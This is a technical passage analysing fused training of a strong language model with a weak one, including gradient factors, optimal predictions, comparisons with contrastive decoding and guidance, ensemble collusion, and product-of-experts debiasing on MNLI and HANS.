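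λ·p_mix(k) / p_s(k) = λ · [p_mix(y) / p_s(y)] · exp((1−λ)Δ).

If the strong model is already confident and mixing lowers the correct token's probability only slightly, the bracket is close to 1. The gradient then changes by a factor of about

λ · exp((1−λ)Δ).

At λ = 1 this factor is 1, so the gradient equals the SFT gradient. The factor's derivative with respect to λ is (1 − λΔ)·exp((1−λ)Δ). If Δ is at most 1, the derivative is positive for every λ below 1, so the factor rises towards 1 and the gradient is never larger than in SFT. If Δ is above 1, the factor peaks at λ = 1/Δ. For a given λ below 1, the gradient is larger than in SFT only if Δ exceeds ln(1/λ)/(1−λ), which is about 1.39 at λ = 0.5.

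| λ | Smallest Δ for a larger gradient | Factor at Δ = 1 | Factor at Δ = 2 | Factor at Δ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 0.99 | 1.10 | 1.34 |
| 0.7 | 1.19 | 0.94 | 1.28 | 2.32 |
| 0.5 | 1.39 | 0.82 | 1.36 | 3.69 |
| 0.3 | 1.72 | 0.60 | 1.22 | 4.93 |
| 0.1 | 2.56 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 3.66 |

At a gap of 1.39, the ratio of the correct token's probability to the wrong token's is four times as high in the strong model as in the weak one. A wrong token is a hard negative if this ratio is even slightly higher in the strong model, so many hard negatives get a smaller gradient than in SFT. In the opening example, Δ is 1 and the approximate factor is 0.82. The exact factor is 0.79, because the correct token has also lost some probability.

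The approximation overestimates the factor when mixing changes the prediction a lot. Under the conditions of Theorem 1, the bracket is at most 1, so the true factor is never larger than the approximate one. With the weak logits (1, 1.5, 0) from the earlier comparison of mixing rules, Δ for the second token is 3.5, and at λ = 0.5 the approximate factor is 2.9 and the true factor is 2.2. Because a probability can't exceed 1, the gradient on a wrong token's strong logit can't exceed λ, however large the gap is.

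Before fused training, the top token's average probability was 0.83 for Chen and colleagues' weak model and 0.85 for their strong one, which suggests a small gap at a typical position. If these were predictions for a single position, with the correct token on top and all the wrong tokens treated as one, Δ would be only about 0.15, and mixing at λ = 0.5 would cut the gradient to about 53% of its SFT value. But a minority of positions could still have large gaps, and those are where hard negatives could matter.

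The gap Δ can also widen during training, since with a frozen weak model it grows by the same amount as the strong margin. Suppose the strong margin in the opening example rises from 3 to 6 while the weak margin stays at 2, so that Δ is 4. The SFT gradient on the second token would be about 0.0025, but the fused gradient is about 0.0089, or 3.6 times as large. Fused training can therefore start with a smaller gradient than SFT and end with a larger one, once the strong margin is well above the weak one.

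### What Adam leaves of this condition

The threshold of 1.39 is based on comparing raw gradients, so it applies directly to SGD with an unchanged learning rate. Adam rescales the gradients, which makes the threshold less strict, although the effect depends on the rest of the training data.

In the opening example, both wrong tokens have a gap of 1, so at λ = 0.5 the fused gradient points in the same direction as the SFT gradient and is 79% as large. If this were true of every example, the strong model would take the same step as in SFT, because Adam cancels any overall increase or decrease in gradient size.

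Suppose that most of the gradient comes from tokens on which the two models agree (Δ ≈ 0). Mixing at λ = 0.5 halves these gradients, and Adam scales them back to roughly their SFT size. The same scaling doubles the effect of any other gradient on the same parameters, so a hard negative with Δ = 1 receives about 1.65 times its SFT push instead of 0.82 times. In this setting, any token with a positive Δ receives a larger push than under SFT.

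Under Adam, training pushes harder on a wrong token than SFT would if mixing scales that token's gradient by a larger factor than it scales the typical gradient. This is only a rough rule, since Adam rescales each parameter separately and large gradients weigh heavily in its average of squares. Apart from the effect of clipping, the rule is a better guide to Chen and colleagues' experiments than either the raw threshold or Theorem 1. It also means that larger gradients alone can't explain an improvement over SFT. The weak model has to change how the training signal is distributed, either between tokens and examples or over the course of training.

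### When the weak model is surer

If the weak model has a larger margin over a wrong token than the strong model does, Δ is negative. The exponential is then below 1, so mixing tends to reduce the token's fused probability, and the multiplier reduces the gradient further. For example, if the strong logits are (1, 1.5, 0) and the weak ones are (4, 1, 0), only the strong model wrongly ranks the second token first. The gradient on that token's logit is 0.547 in SFT but 0.105 with fusion at λ = 0.5, less than a fifth as large, even though the strong model still needs to learn this example.

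Chen and colleagues acknowledge this problem but expect it to affect a small fraction of tokens. They say the overall benefit depends on the much larger number of tokens for which the weak model is less sure. Their example selection gives extra weight to examples on which the strong model has become less certain than the weak one, so the strong model may train on those examples more often but learn less from each. Debiasing, by contrast, aims in part to reduce the training signal on examples that the weak model already answers confidently and correctly.

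The signal can shrink even when both models give the correct token the same probability. Suppose both give it 50%, but the strong model gives the two wrong tokens 45% and 5%, while the weak model gives them 5% and 45%. An equal log-linear mix raises the correct token to 62.5%, because each model gives a low probability to the wrong token the other favors. The upward gradient on the correct token falls from 0.5 in SFT to 0.19. Theorem 1 doesn't apply here because the weak model's margin over one of the wrong tokens is larger than the strong model's. Comparing the models' overall confidence therefore isn't enough to predict the effect of mixing.

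### The limits of λ

As λ approaches 1, p_mix approaches p_s, the multiplier approaches 1, and fused training becomes SFT. Near this limit, the factor on a confident strong model's gradient is approximately 1 + (1−λ)(Δ−1), so the weak model's effect shrinks in proportion to its weight, 1−λ. At λ = 0.9, a gap of Δ = 4 raises the raw gradient by only a third.

As λ approaches 0, p_mix approaches p_w, and the gradient on the strong logits approaches λ(p_w − e_y). Under SGD, the updates shrink to zero with λ. Under Adam, the multiplier cancels until the gradients become small enough for ε to matter, so the strong model can keep taking steps of ordinary size. But those steps follow p_w − e_y, which is the weak model's error and hardly depends on what the strong model predicts. If the weak model is frozen, the strong model keeps receiving nearly the same correction, even when its own answer is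 already right, until its logits have moved far enough to change the fused prediction despite being scaled by λ. If both models are training, the weak one can remove most of the fused error by itself. Chen and colleagues warn that a very low λ risks underfitting, and in their experiments average accuracy was highest when λ was between about 0.42 and 0.48.

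## What remains in the strong model when the weak one is removed

The trainer computes the loss on the fused prediction but deploys the strong model alone. If the weak model is frozen, a short calculation gives the predictions that training moves the strong model towards. If both models train, the loss does not determine the strong model's predictions.

### The optimum with a frozen weak model

Suppose a context occurs many times in the training data with varying next tokens, and let p* be the distribution of those tokens. Average cross-entropy is lowest when the prediction equals p*. In SFT, the strong model's own prediction p_s has to equal p*, but in fused training the fused prediction does:

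p_s(k)^λ · p_w(k)^(1−λ) / Z = p*(k).

If the strong model is flexible enough to produce any distribution, solving for p_s gives

p_s(k) ∝ p*(k)^(1/λ) / p_w(k)^((1−λ)/λ),

where ∝ means that the right-hand side still needs rescaling to add up to one. In a product of experts, both exponents are 1 and the optimum is p*/p_w. Either way, the weak model's probabilities end up in the denominator. The strong model has to supply whatever the weak one lacks, and it has to cancel the weak model's mistakes in advance.

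The same result is easier to read in margins. Let m* be the log of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities in the data, and m_w the same quantity for the weak model. The strong model's optimal margin is

m_s = m* + ((1−λ)/λ)·(m* − m_w),

so it overshoots the data in the direction away from the weak model. At λ = 0.5, it overshoots by the full difference between the data and the weak model. In a product of experts, m_s = m* − m_w, so the strong model learns the difference and nothing else.

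| Data p* | Weak model p_w | Strong model alone, λ = 0.5 | Strong model alone, product of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | (0.83, 0.085, 0.085) | (0.48, 0.17, 0.34) |
| (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | uniform | (0.91, 0.07, 0.02) | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) |
| (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | uniform |
| (0.45, 0.40, 0.15) | (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | (0.27, 0.64, 0.09) | (0.21, 0.57, 0.21) |

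In the first row, the weak model gives the second token twice the probability it has in the data, and the strong model compensates by giving it less than half. The product of experts also raises the third token to 34%, though it is correct only 10% of the time, because the weak model has already accounted for most of the first token's lead.

The two rules differ most in the third row, where the weak model already matches the data. With a product of experts, the strong model has nothing left to learn, so its optimum is a uniform guess. With λ = 0.5, the two models' logits are averaged, so the strong model must also match the data for the average to equal the target.

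Linear mixing has a similar optimum, with subtraction in place of division: p_s = (p* − (1−λ)p_w)/λ. For the first row, this gives (0.9, 0, 0.1). The strong model would assign zero probability to a token that is correct one time in five, because the weak model's half of the average already supplies all of that probability. If the formula gives a negative number, no strong model can make the fused prediction match the data.

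The optimum for SFT is p*. No other distribution predicts the data better, and always choosing the top token of p* gives the highest possible accuracy. A strong model that had already reached p* could therefore gain nothing from fused training, and might get worse. Fused training can help only where real training falls short of p*, for example because the data are limited or because SFT gradients fade before the model has learned to separate similar cases.

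Fine-tuning data also differ from the calculation because a long prompt usually appears only once, with one answer. For that prompt, p* puts all its probability on one token, so the optimum requires infinite margins in both SFT and fused training. The weak model then affects how far the strong model has moved when training stops. Suppose training stops at a fused margin of 6, with λ = 0.5. The strong margin is then 12 minus the weak margin, so it is 10 if the weak margin is 2, and 7 if the weak margin is 5. The formula for p* still describes a tendency across similar prompts, because the strong model can't treat every prompt separately.

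### What a product of experts leaves out

Sanh and colleagues analyzed the gradients of a product of experts for a binary classifier. If the weak model is confident and right, the strong model's gradient vanishes early, and in the extreme case the example contributes nothing. If the weak model is confident and wrong, the strong model keeps receiving a gradient even after it classifies the example correctly by itself. If the weak model gives both answers the same probability, the gradient is the same as in SFT, as in the second row of the table.

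Without the weak model, the strong model is less accurate on ordinary test data, where the weak model's knowledge would still be useful. On MNLI, a large inference dataset, BERT-base alone scored 84.5% after ordinary fine-tuning and 81.4% after training in a product of experts with the much smaller TinyBERT, both averaged over six runs. The product-of-experts training did improve its score on a test set designed so that a known shortcut fails.

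Sanh and colleagues recovered part of the drop by adding the strong model's own cross-entropy to the fused one, which brought the score to 83.3%. The extra term moves the strong model's optimal prediction back towards the data. Suppose one of two answers is correct 80% of the time and the weak model gives it a probability of 70%. Training with the product of experts alone would leave the strong model at 63%. With both losses weighted equally, its optimum rises to about 73%.

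### Which distortions greedy decoding hides

A model that decodes greedily always outputs its most likely token, so changes in the token probabilities affect its output only if they change which token is most likely.

A uniform weak model produces a change of this kind. Its logits are all equal, so the fused logits are λz_s plus a constant, and the strong model's optimal logits are 1/λ times those of SFT. At λ = 0.5, this doubles every margin and raises the top token's probability from 70% to 91%, but the order of the tokens stays the same. This sharpening has the same effect as sampling from the SFT model at a temperature of 0.5. Greedy decoding still gives the same output as the SFT model, but under random sampling the sharpened model gives less varied answers and appears more certain than the data justify.

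In the last row of the table, the first token is correct slightly more often than the second in the data, but the strong model gives the second token 64%, so greedy decoding would output it every time. Setting m_s below zero gives the condition for this reversal. At the optimum, the strong model ranks a second token above the best one if the weak model's margin for the best token is more than 1/(1−λ) times the margin in the data, which is twice that margin when λ = 0.5. With a product of experts, the order reverses as soon as the weak model's margin is larger than the margin in the data.

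The weak model causes this reversal by being too confident in the right answer. If it prefers a wrong answer, the strong model compensates by favoring the right one more. Suppose an answer is correct 80% of the time and the weak model gives it a probability of 90%. At the optimum for a product of experts, the strong model gives that answer only 31% and would get the question wrong by itself. With λ = 0.5, the strong model still gives it 64%, and the weak model would need to be more than 94% confident in it for the strong model to prefer a wrong answer.

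Near-ties are the most likely to reverse, since a small true margin is easy to exceed. Raising λ makes a reversal less likely. In the last row of the table, λ = 0.9 would keep the first token just ahead, at 43.0% to 42.6%.

If the weak model is never more confident in the best token than the data justify, no reversal can occur, and in the strong model the best token's margin over every other token is at least as large as in the data. This condition, which resembles the one in Chen and colleagues' Theorem 1, often holds for an early checkpoint that is just less confident than the finished model. It often fails for a classifier that has learned a shortcut, because the classifier can be nearly certain of the right answer on examples where the shortcut works.

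### Sharpening as a rival explanation

Chen and colleagues argue that the weak model contributes a structured direction and does more than shrink the logits. They reject the explanation that fused training mainly enlarges the strong model's margins. If that explanation were right, it would not matter to which wrong answers the weak model assigned high probability.

Chen and colleagues use greedy decoding for their main results, which rules out the simplest version of the sharpening account. Multiplying a finished model's logits by two can't change any greedy answer, so it can't raise an average from 64.2% to 69.1%. But the multiplier could still affect training. If the loss uses the strong model's logits multiplied by one half, the gradients last longer than in SFT. The additional updates change parameters that all prompts share, and could change which token ranks highest on a new problem.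 Replacing the weak logits with zeros would test this, since it keeps the multiplier and removes all information from the weak model, but Chen and colleagues don't describe such an ablation.

Their measurements of the trained model, which cover 200 training examples, give mixed evidence:

| Comparison | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model before and after fused training | Average probability of the top token | 0.85 | 0.83 |
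| | Entropy | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| | Length of the logits with their mean subtracted | 1,240 | 1,230 |

| Comparison | Measure | SFT | Fused method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models at the third epoch | Standard deviation of the logits | 2.93 | 3.45 |
| | Correct token's logit minus the mean of the others | 33.79 | 35.20 |

During fused training, the strong model became slightly less sharp: its entropy, which is higher when probability is less concentrated, rose, and the top token's probability fell. Yet at the third epoch, the logits from the fused method were more spread out than those from SFT. A simple multiplier doesn't fit this comparison well either, because it would raise both measures of spread by the same percentage, and they rose by 18% and 4%. Neither comparison comes near the doubling that a uniform weak model would eventually produce at λ = 0.5.

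Like the centered length, the standard deviation is computed over the whole vocabulary, so it can grow without any change in the few margins that matter. Entropy depends mainly on the plausible tokens, so it is the better measure here, but Chen and colleagues report it only for the comparison before and after fused training.

Sharpening could more easily explain their results with random sampling. They drew 64 answers to each problem at a temperature of 0.7 and compared their method with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. On AMC23, a set of competition problems, a single sample was correct 49.5% of the time for their method and 42.8% for DPO. At least one of the 64 samples was correct on 77.5% of problems for their method and 75.0% for DPO. On MATH500, their method led by 4.4 points with one sample and trailed by 0.2 points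 with 64.

A sharper model would show this pattern, because it does well on the first attempt and gains less from further ones. A model that is simply better would also show it on a benchmark where both methods approach the maximum score. Sampling from the SFT model at a temperature that gives both models the same entropy would help distinguish these explanations.

### Subtracting the weak model at decoding time

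Contrastive decoding, which Li, Holtzman and colleagues proposed in 2022, also divides by a weak model's probabilities. It uses two already trained language models, one large and one small, and scores each candidate token by its log-probability under the large model minus its log-probability under the small one. The idea is that both models share faults such as repetition, which are more pronounced in the small one.

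If the large model matches the data exactly, this score is log(p*/p_w). A strong model trained to the optimum in a product of experts with the same weak model has log-probabilities equal to that score, apart from a constant. Greedy decoding would therefore choose the same token whether the weak logits are added during training and then removed, or left out of training and subtracted at the end.

For a log-linear mix at λ = 0.5, the optimum corresponds to twice the large model's logits minus the small model's. This gives the large model's logits more weight than plain contrastive decoding does, and so reverses the order of tokens less often.

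Contrastive decoding also has a safeguard that fused training lacks. It only allows tokens whose probability under the large model is at least a set fraction of the top token's. Without this rule, a token could be chosen because the small model gives it an even lower probability than the large one does. Suppose the data probabilities are (0.7, 0.299, 0.001), and the weak model gives the third token a probability of one in 100,000 and divides the rest equally between the other two. At the product-of-experts optimum, the strong model alone gives the third token about 98%. At λ = 0.5 it gives about 8%, still eighty times the token's probability in the data. A real network would probably never fit such a rare token so exactly, although doing so would lower the loss.

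The two methods also subtract the weak model at different times. Contrastive decoding runs both models for every token it generates, and the user can change the strength of the subtraction or turn it off. During fine-tuning, fused training builds the subtraction into the strong model's parameters, where it can also interact with everything else the model is learning. Applying contrastive decoding to a model trained this way would subtract the weak model twice.

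### Building guidance into a model

Image generators provide a closer match to the λ-weighted version. Many of them use guidance, in which the generator makes one prediction with the user's prompt and one without it, then moves further in the direction from the second to the first. If the predictions are z_c and z_u, the guided prediction is

z_c + s·(z_c − z_u),

where s sets the strength. Guidance makes images match the prompt better, at the cost of variety and of a second prediction at every step.

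*Visual Generation Without Guidance* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) removes the second prediction by building guidance into training. The trainer mixes the output of the model that will later generate images with an unconditional prediction, in proportions β and 1−β, and applies the ordinary loss to the mix. Afterwards the first model generates images alone. With β in the role of λ, its optimum is

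z_s = z_c + ((1−λ)/λ)·(z_c − z_u),

which is the guidance formula with s = (1−λ)/λ. It is also the optimum for a frozen weak model, written in outputs instead of margins. A λ of 0.5 corresponds to a strength of 1, and a λ of 0.25 to a strength of 3.

The unconditional prediction corresponds to a weak model that receives only part of the input, like the classifier given hypotheses without their premises. It still learns during training, but it gets no gradient from the mixed loss, so it can't learn part of what the generator should learn. A diffusion model generates an image by gradually removing noise, and its outputs are estimates of that noise rather than logits. The same algebra applies, but averaging these estimates involves no softmax, so the statements about token probabilities don't carry over.

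The biggest difference is the purpose of the overshoot. Guidance overshoots deliberately to trade variety for fidelity, and the network receives β as an input so that the user can adjust it. When a language model trains at a fixed λ, the overshoot is a side effect that the trainer can't separate from whatever else the model has learned.

### Why joint training leaves the strong model undetermined

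If the weak model trains too, it no longer determines the strong model's optimum. At λ = 0.5, adding any amount to one of the strong model's logits and subtracting the same amount from the weak model's logit for that token leaves the fused prediction unchanged.

In the first row of the table, a strong model at (0.83, 0.085, 0.085) and a weak one at (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) fit the data exactly. Swapping their predictions leaves the fused loss unchanged, but the strong model, which the trainer keeps, is then at (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). A strong model at (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) would fit equally well with a weak one at about (0.94, 0.02, 0.04), but on its own it would give the wrong token the highest probability.

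The loss is the same for all of these pairs, so the result depends on where the models start and how they respond to gradients. If both respond in the same way, then at λ = 0.5 they receive the same logit gradient and move together, so the difference between them stays constant. A strong model that starts at p* then overshoots by half as much as it would if the weak model were frozen, and it ends up giving the first token a probability of 77% instead of 83%. Real models don't respond identically, so the difference between them can drift over a long run.

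Webb, Reynolds and colleagues (2019), in *To Ensemble or Not Ensemble*, calculated how weakly the loss controls this difference. They trained ensembles on a blend of two losses, the loss of the combined prediction and the average of the members' separate losses. The joint share is the weight on the combined prediction's loss. For models that each output a single number, the blended loss rises 1/(1 − joint share) times as steeply around its minimum when the members change together as when they change in opposite directions. This ratio is 10 at a joint share of 0.9. At a joint share of 1, which is fully joint training, opposite changes do not raise the loss.

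### Learner collusion

Jeffares and colleagues tested whether jointly trained models make such opposite changes, which they call learner collusion. They trained ensembles of 5 to 20 small networks to predict numbers in four tabular datasets. They raised the joint share from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and repeated this ten times.

Disagreement between members stayed fairly low for most joint shares, then rose sharply near 1, where members often differed more from their own average than that average differed from the correct answer. Jeffares and colleagues removed from each member's predictions its constant offset from the ensemble average, which leaves the combined prediction unchanged. With fully joint training, this typically removed about half of the disagreement, which means that much of it did not depend on the individual example.

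Their third test is the most relevant to discarding the weak model of a pair, which removes half of a two-member ensemble. They removed 20%, 40% or 60% of the members at random after training and measured the remaining ensemble. Removing members did little harm at most joint shares, but the error rose sharply when the joint share was near 1.

These tests used regression, where a constant offset is easy to measure. The corresponding change in a classifier would raise one class's logit in one model and lower it in the other. Jeffares and colleagues also found that fully joint training gave the worst accuracy on the image classification datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whether they averaged probabilities or logits. They tried to prevent collusion by leaving out random members in each training batch. This reduced disagreement, but each member saw less data and became weaker, which cancelled the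 benefit.

### When one model dominates

Webb and colleagues averaged logits throughout, so their experiments are closer to log-linear mixing. They trained ensembles of DenseNets, a type of image classifier, on CIFAR-100. These are the error rates of the complete ensembles:

| Ensemble | Separate training | Joint share 0.5 | Joint share 0.9 | Fully joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 large networks | 17.8% | 18.8% | 20.3% | 22.1% |
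| 8 medium networks | 19.9% | 20.0% | 22.4% | 25.7% |
| 16 small networks | 25.0% | 23.5% | 25.9% | 29.6% |

Fully joint training did worst in every row. In these ensembles, one network performed well by itself while the others performed poorly, even on the training data. Webb and colleagues call this model dominance. The network with the lowest error at the end of the third epoch always dominated. They explain that once one network fits the data closely, it can reduce the combined error almost alone, so the others stop receiving much gradient.

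Much smaller networks behaved differently. Webb and colleagues divided about 815,000 parameters among 256 networks with four hidden units each, and trained them to classify pictures of clothing. Training the networks separately gave an error of 16.3%. Training them with a joint share of 0.95 reduced the error to 10.3%, close to the 10.2% of a single network with the same total number of parameters. Networks too small to solve the problem alone benefit from dividing the work, but each one then depends on the others.

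A capable language model is more like the large networks, which suggests that one model would come to dominate. For a weak–strong pair, this may be harmless or even useful if the strong model dominates. In Chen and colleagues' method, the strong model starts with an advantage because it has already been through SFT. They also remark that a jointly trained weak model can lose mathematical ability, which would be consistent with the strong model dominating, though they give no scores. However, the comparison with ensembles is loose, because the DenseNets started from random parameters and trained for hundreds of passes through the data, whereas the language models start from pretrained parameters and train for only a few passes.

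Keeping a small part of the loss on the separate predictions may be enough to prevent the dependence. With the 256 small networks, a joint share of 0.99 matched the accuracy of fully joint training, and the ensemble kept that accuracy after losing more than half of its members. In the calculation for single-number outputs, only the remaining 1% penalizes opposite changes. The strong model's own cross-entropy, which Sanh and colleagues added for a different reason, would do the same in a weak–strong pair.

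Chen and colleagues' published algorithm has no such term. Only the strong model's starting point and the short training run limit how much it can come to depend on the weak model. Their benchmark scores are for the strong model alone, so any dependence that developed did not cancel the improvement they report.

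## The weak model as a carrier of shortcuts

In a product of experts, the strong model's optimal distribution is the data distribution divided by the weak model's distribution. The strong model therefore omits whatever the weak model has fully learned, which is useful if the weak model has learned only what the strong model should avoid. Between 2019 and 2021, researchers used this to keep language classifiers from learning shortcuts. The strong model was usually BERT-base, which is very small by current standards.

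### The word-overlap shortcut

Most of this work tested the same shortcut. In MNLI, a hypothesis that reuses the premise's words often follows from it, so a classifier can do well by answering "entailment" whenever the words overlap. The HANS test set has 30,000 sentence pairs, built from templates, in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise but only half of the hypotheses follow. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctor", and "The senator near the lawyer danced" does not entail "The lawyer danced". Sanh and colleagues reported that after ordinary fine-tuning on MNLI, BERT-base got 98% of the entailed pairs right but only 27% of the non-entailed pairs.

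A small invented example shows how the weak model removes the gradient that would teach the strong model the shortcut. Suppose 90% of the high-overlap pairs in the training data are entailments, and a weak model that uses only word overlap gives "entailment" a probability of 90% on all of them. The strong model starts by giving each of the three labels a probability of one third. In SFT, the average gradient on its entailment logit is 1/3 − 0.9, or −0.57, so training raises that logit whenever overlap is high. In a product of experts, the fused prediction already starts at 90%. Each pair that fits the shortcut pushes the logit up with a gradient of size 0.1, and each exception pushes it down with a gradient of size 0.9. There are nine fitting pairs for every exception, so the two effects cancel. The strong model can then lower the loss only by learning what distinguishes the exceptions.

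### The bias product and its assumption

The simplest method that Clark and colleagues proposed in 2019 is the bias product, their name for a product of experts with a frozen weak model:

p_mix = softmax(log p_s + log p_w).

For HANS, the weak model was a linear classifier with five features, such as whether every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise.

Bayes' rule justifies the product under one assumption. Split the input into the shortcut features b and everything else, r. If b and r are independent once the label y is known, then

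p(y | b, r) ∝ p(y | r) · p(y | b) / p(y).

The weak model supplies p(y | b), and p(y) makes no difference when all labels are equally common, as they roughly are in MNLI. To complete the product, the strong model has to supply p(y | r), the prediction without the shortcut.

Clark and colleagues built a synthetic version of MNLI to show what happens when the assumption fails. In 80% of the training examples, a marker in front of the hypothesis matched the correct label 90% of the time, and the hypothesis ended in a 0. In the other 20%, the marker was random and the hypothesis ended in a 1. The weak model saw only the marker, so its predictions followed the marker in both groups. The strong model could also see the final digit, which indicates whether the weak model's prediction is informative.

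On the examples ending in 1, the fused prediction can match the data only if the strong model cancels the weak model's contribution, and the strong model learned to do this. It learned to avoid the label indicated by the front marker, giving it an average probability of 22.5%, whereas a model that ignored the marker would give it 33%. With random markers at test time, the bias product still scored 71.9%, which was better than the 63.2% from ordinary training but worse than the 78.9% from a model trained on random markers.

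### A weight learned for each example

Learned-Mixin, also from the 2019 paper, lets the strong model adjust the weak model's influence on each example:

p_mix = softmax(log p_s + g(x)·log p_w), with g(x) = log(1 + exp(v·h(x))).

Here h(x) is the strong model's last hidden layer, and v is a vector trained along with the strong model. The weak model stays frozen. The weight g is never negative. At g = 0 the method becomes SFT, and at g = 1 it becomes the bias product. Apart from the overall scale, g corresponds to (1−λ)/λ in log-linear mixing.

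On the synthetic data, g averaged 1.91 when the marker was informative and almost exactly zero when it was random. The strong model no longer had to cancel anything, and accuracy rose to 75.8%.

The fused loss, however, does not determine which model supplies the shortcut. The strong model can learn the shortcut itself and reduce g to zero, after which the weak model contributes nothing. This is the same freedom that causes trouble in joint training, and it appears here even with a frozen weak model because the weight can still change. The variant Learned-Mixin +H therefore adds a penalty to the loss, a constant times

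H(softmax(g(x)·log p_w)),

where H is the entropy. Entropy is highest for a uniform prediction, which is what g = 0 produces, so the penalty pushes g up.

Clark and colleagues saw this collapse on a reading-comprehension test whose passages contain distracting sentences. The average g fell to 0.13, and the F1 score (which gives partial credit for overlapping words) was 42.3, about the same as the 42.5 from ordinary training. The penalty raised g to 5.16 and the score to 51.8, but the score on ordinary passages fell from 80.6 to 75.9. They tuned the penalty's strength on the challenge test set itself, so the improvement may be overstated.

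The extra flexibility did not help on HANS, where the bias product scored 67.9%, Learned-Mixin 64.0% and Learned-Mixin +H 66.2%. The paper's reweighting method, which fuses no logits, did better than all three at 69.2%.

### Fitting the residual

He and colleagues arrived at the same product in 2019 from a different starting point. They describe the strong model as fitting the residual, meaning whatever the weak model fails to explain. They freeze the weak model and minimise the cross-entropy of softmax(z_s + z_w). Apart from a constant, this loss equals

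−log p_s(y) + log Σ_k p_w(k)·p_s(k).

The first term is the SFT loss. The second grows as the two models' predictions overlap, so it penalises the strong model for matching the weak model's prediction, even where that prediction is right.

They compared three weak models. One was a BERT classifier that read only the hypothesis, another added up the word vectors of each sentence and so ignored word order, and the last used hand-built features such as word overlap and negation. For HANS they report the F1 score on non-entailed pairs, which combines how many of these pairs the model finds with how often its "not entailed" answers are right. The table shows this score separately for pairs with reordered words, pairs whose hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, and pairs whose hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise.

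| Weak model added to BERT | MNLI accuracy | Reordered words | Unbroken stretch | Grammatical unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 84.5% | 7.8 | 0.4 | 11.9 |
| hypothesis only | 84.3% | 79.8 | 23.7 | 40.8 |
| word vectors | 82.1% | 75.2 | 29.5 | 40.3 |
| hand-built features | 81.7% | 70.9 | 41.2 | 61.0 |

The hand-built features, which target word overlap, gave the best results on two of the three kinds. On reordered words, the hypothesis-only model did best, even though it can't detect overlap because it never sees the premise. This result is hard to explain if the weak model helps only by carrying the shortcut that the test targets.

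The difference may have a more mundane cause, since He et al. trained BERT for eight passes through the data in the fused version and four in the ordinary one. Scores on reordered words also vary widely between runs. He et al.'s ordinary BERT had an F1 score of 7.8, which means it found only about 4% of the non-entailed pairs, while Clark et al.'s ordinary BERT classified 49% of such pairs correctly. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, by Mendelson and Belinkov, reports an average of 39% across five runs of ordinary training, with a standard deviation of 19 points.

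### Training the two models together

The end-to-end version by Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues uses the same product, but the weak model keeps learning from its own loss while the strong one trains. This raised HANS accuracy from 61.9% to 66.3%, averaged over four runs, while MNLI accuracy fell from 84.5% to 84.2%. Training both models together gave about the same result as training the weak model first and freezing it.

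They also tested whether the benefit depends on which shortcut the weak model has learned. Besides HANS, they used a "hard" set of MNLI examples that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong.

| Weak models in the product | Hard MNLI examples | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| none | 77.6% | 61.9% |
| hypothesis only | 79.2% | 60.4% |
| word overlap | 77.9% | 66.3% |
| both | 78.6% | 68.0% |

Each weak model helped mainly on the test that targets its own shortcut, and using both helped on both tests. These results are the clearest support for the shortcut account. They would be hard to explain if fusing worked only by changing the scale of the logits. They also conflict with He and colleagues' finding that a hypothesis-only model helps on HANS.

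### A small model instead of a hand-built one

The methods described so far require someone to identify the shortcut first. Sanh and colleagues used the same product but replaced the hand-built model with a frozen TinyBERT, because they expected such a low-capacity model to learn mostly shortcuts.

To check this, they examined 1,000 training examples on which TinyBERT was confident and wrong. In 43% of them, it had predicted "contradiction" and the hypothesis contained a negation. In another 43%, it had predicted "entailment" and the two sentences shared at least five words. Two known shortcuts therefore accounted for most of its confident mistakes. On HANS, it labeled nearly every pair "entailment" and got 0.4% of the non-entailed pairs right.

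The product raised BERT-base's accuracy on non-entailed HANS pairs from 26.7% to 56.4%, but lowered it on entailed pairs from 98.1% to 81.1%. Adding the strong model's own cross-entropy gave 41.4% on non-entailed pairs and 94.5% on entailed pairs. The extra loss reversed part of both the gain and the drop, as it did on ordinary MNLI data.

### How weak the weak model should be

Sanh and colleagues repeated the experiment with weak models of 4.4 to 41.4 million parameters. As the weak model grew, the strong model's accuracy on non-entailed HANS pairs rose for a while, and its accuracy on MNLI fell, slowly at first and then sharply. With the largest weak model, BERT-base scored 97% on the non-entailed pairs, 3% on the entailed pairs and 28% on MNLI, below the 33% expected from guessing. It was answering "not entailed" to almost every HANS pair, so the 97% is not evidence that it understood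 the sentences.

The formula for the optimum predicts this failure, because a larger weak model is right on more examples and more confident about them. That leaves the strong model less to learn and can push it towards wrong answers.

The gap between the two models matters more than the weak model's size. He et al. also tried a strong model that compares individual words and ignores their order. When they trained it in combination with a weak model that sums word vectors, its accuracy on MNLI fell from 72.2% to 56.3%, while BERT lost only 2.4 points with the same weak model. The weak model could already learn most of what the word-comparing model could.

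Clark and colleagues found the same limit in their later work on mixed-capacity ensembles. They chose relatively capable weak models with at most half the strong model's parameters. When they trained these alone and then froze them, the strong model always did poorly, sometimes close to chance. For MNLI, the weak model was a modified version of the word-comparing model, so it was probably somewhat more accurate than TinyBERT. The range of useful weak models may be quite narrow.

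### Mixed-capacity ensembles

To use a more capable weak model, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020), in *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, trained both models jointly. Each model k produces a distribution f_k, and the overall frequency of each label, p(y), enters separately so that the product does not count it twice:

p_mix = softmax(log f_s + log f_w + log p(y)).

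The loss is the cross-entropy of this prediction plus 0.2 times the cross-entropy of the weak model's own prediction, softmax(log f_w + log p(y)). The fused loss updates both models. Because of the extra term, the loss is lower when the weak model learns the simple patterns. The strong model has to learn the patterns that are too complex for the weak one.

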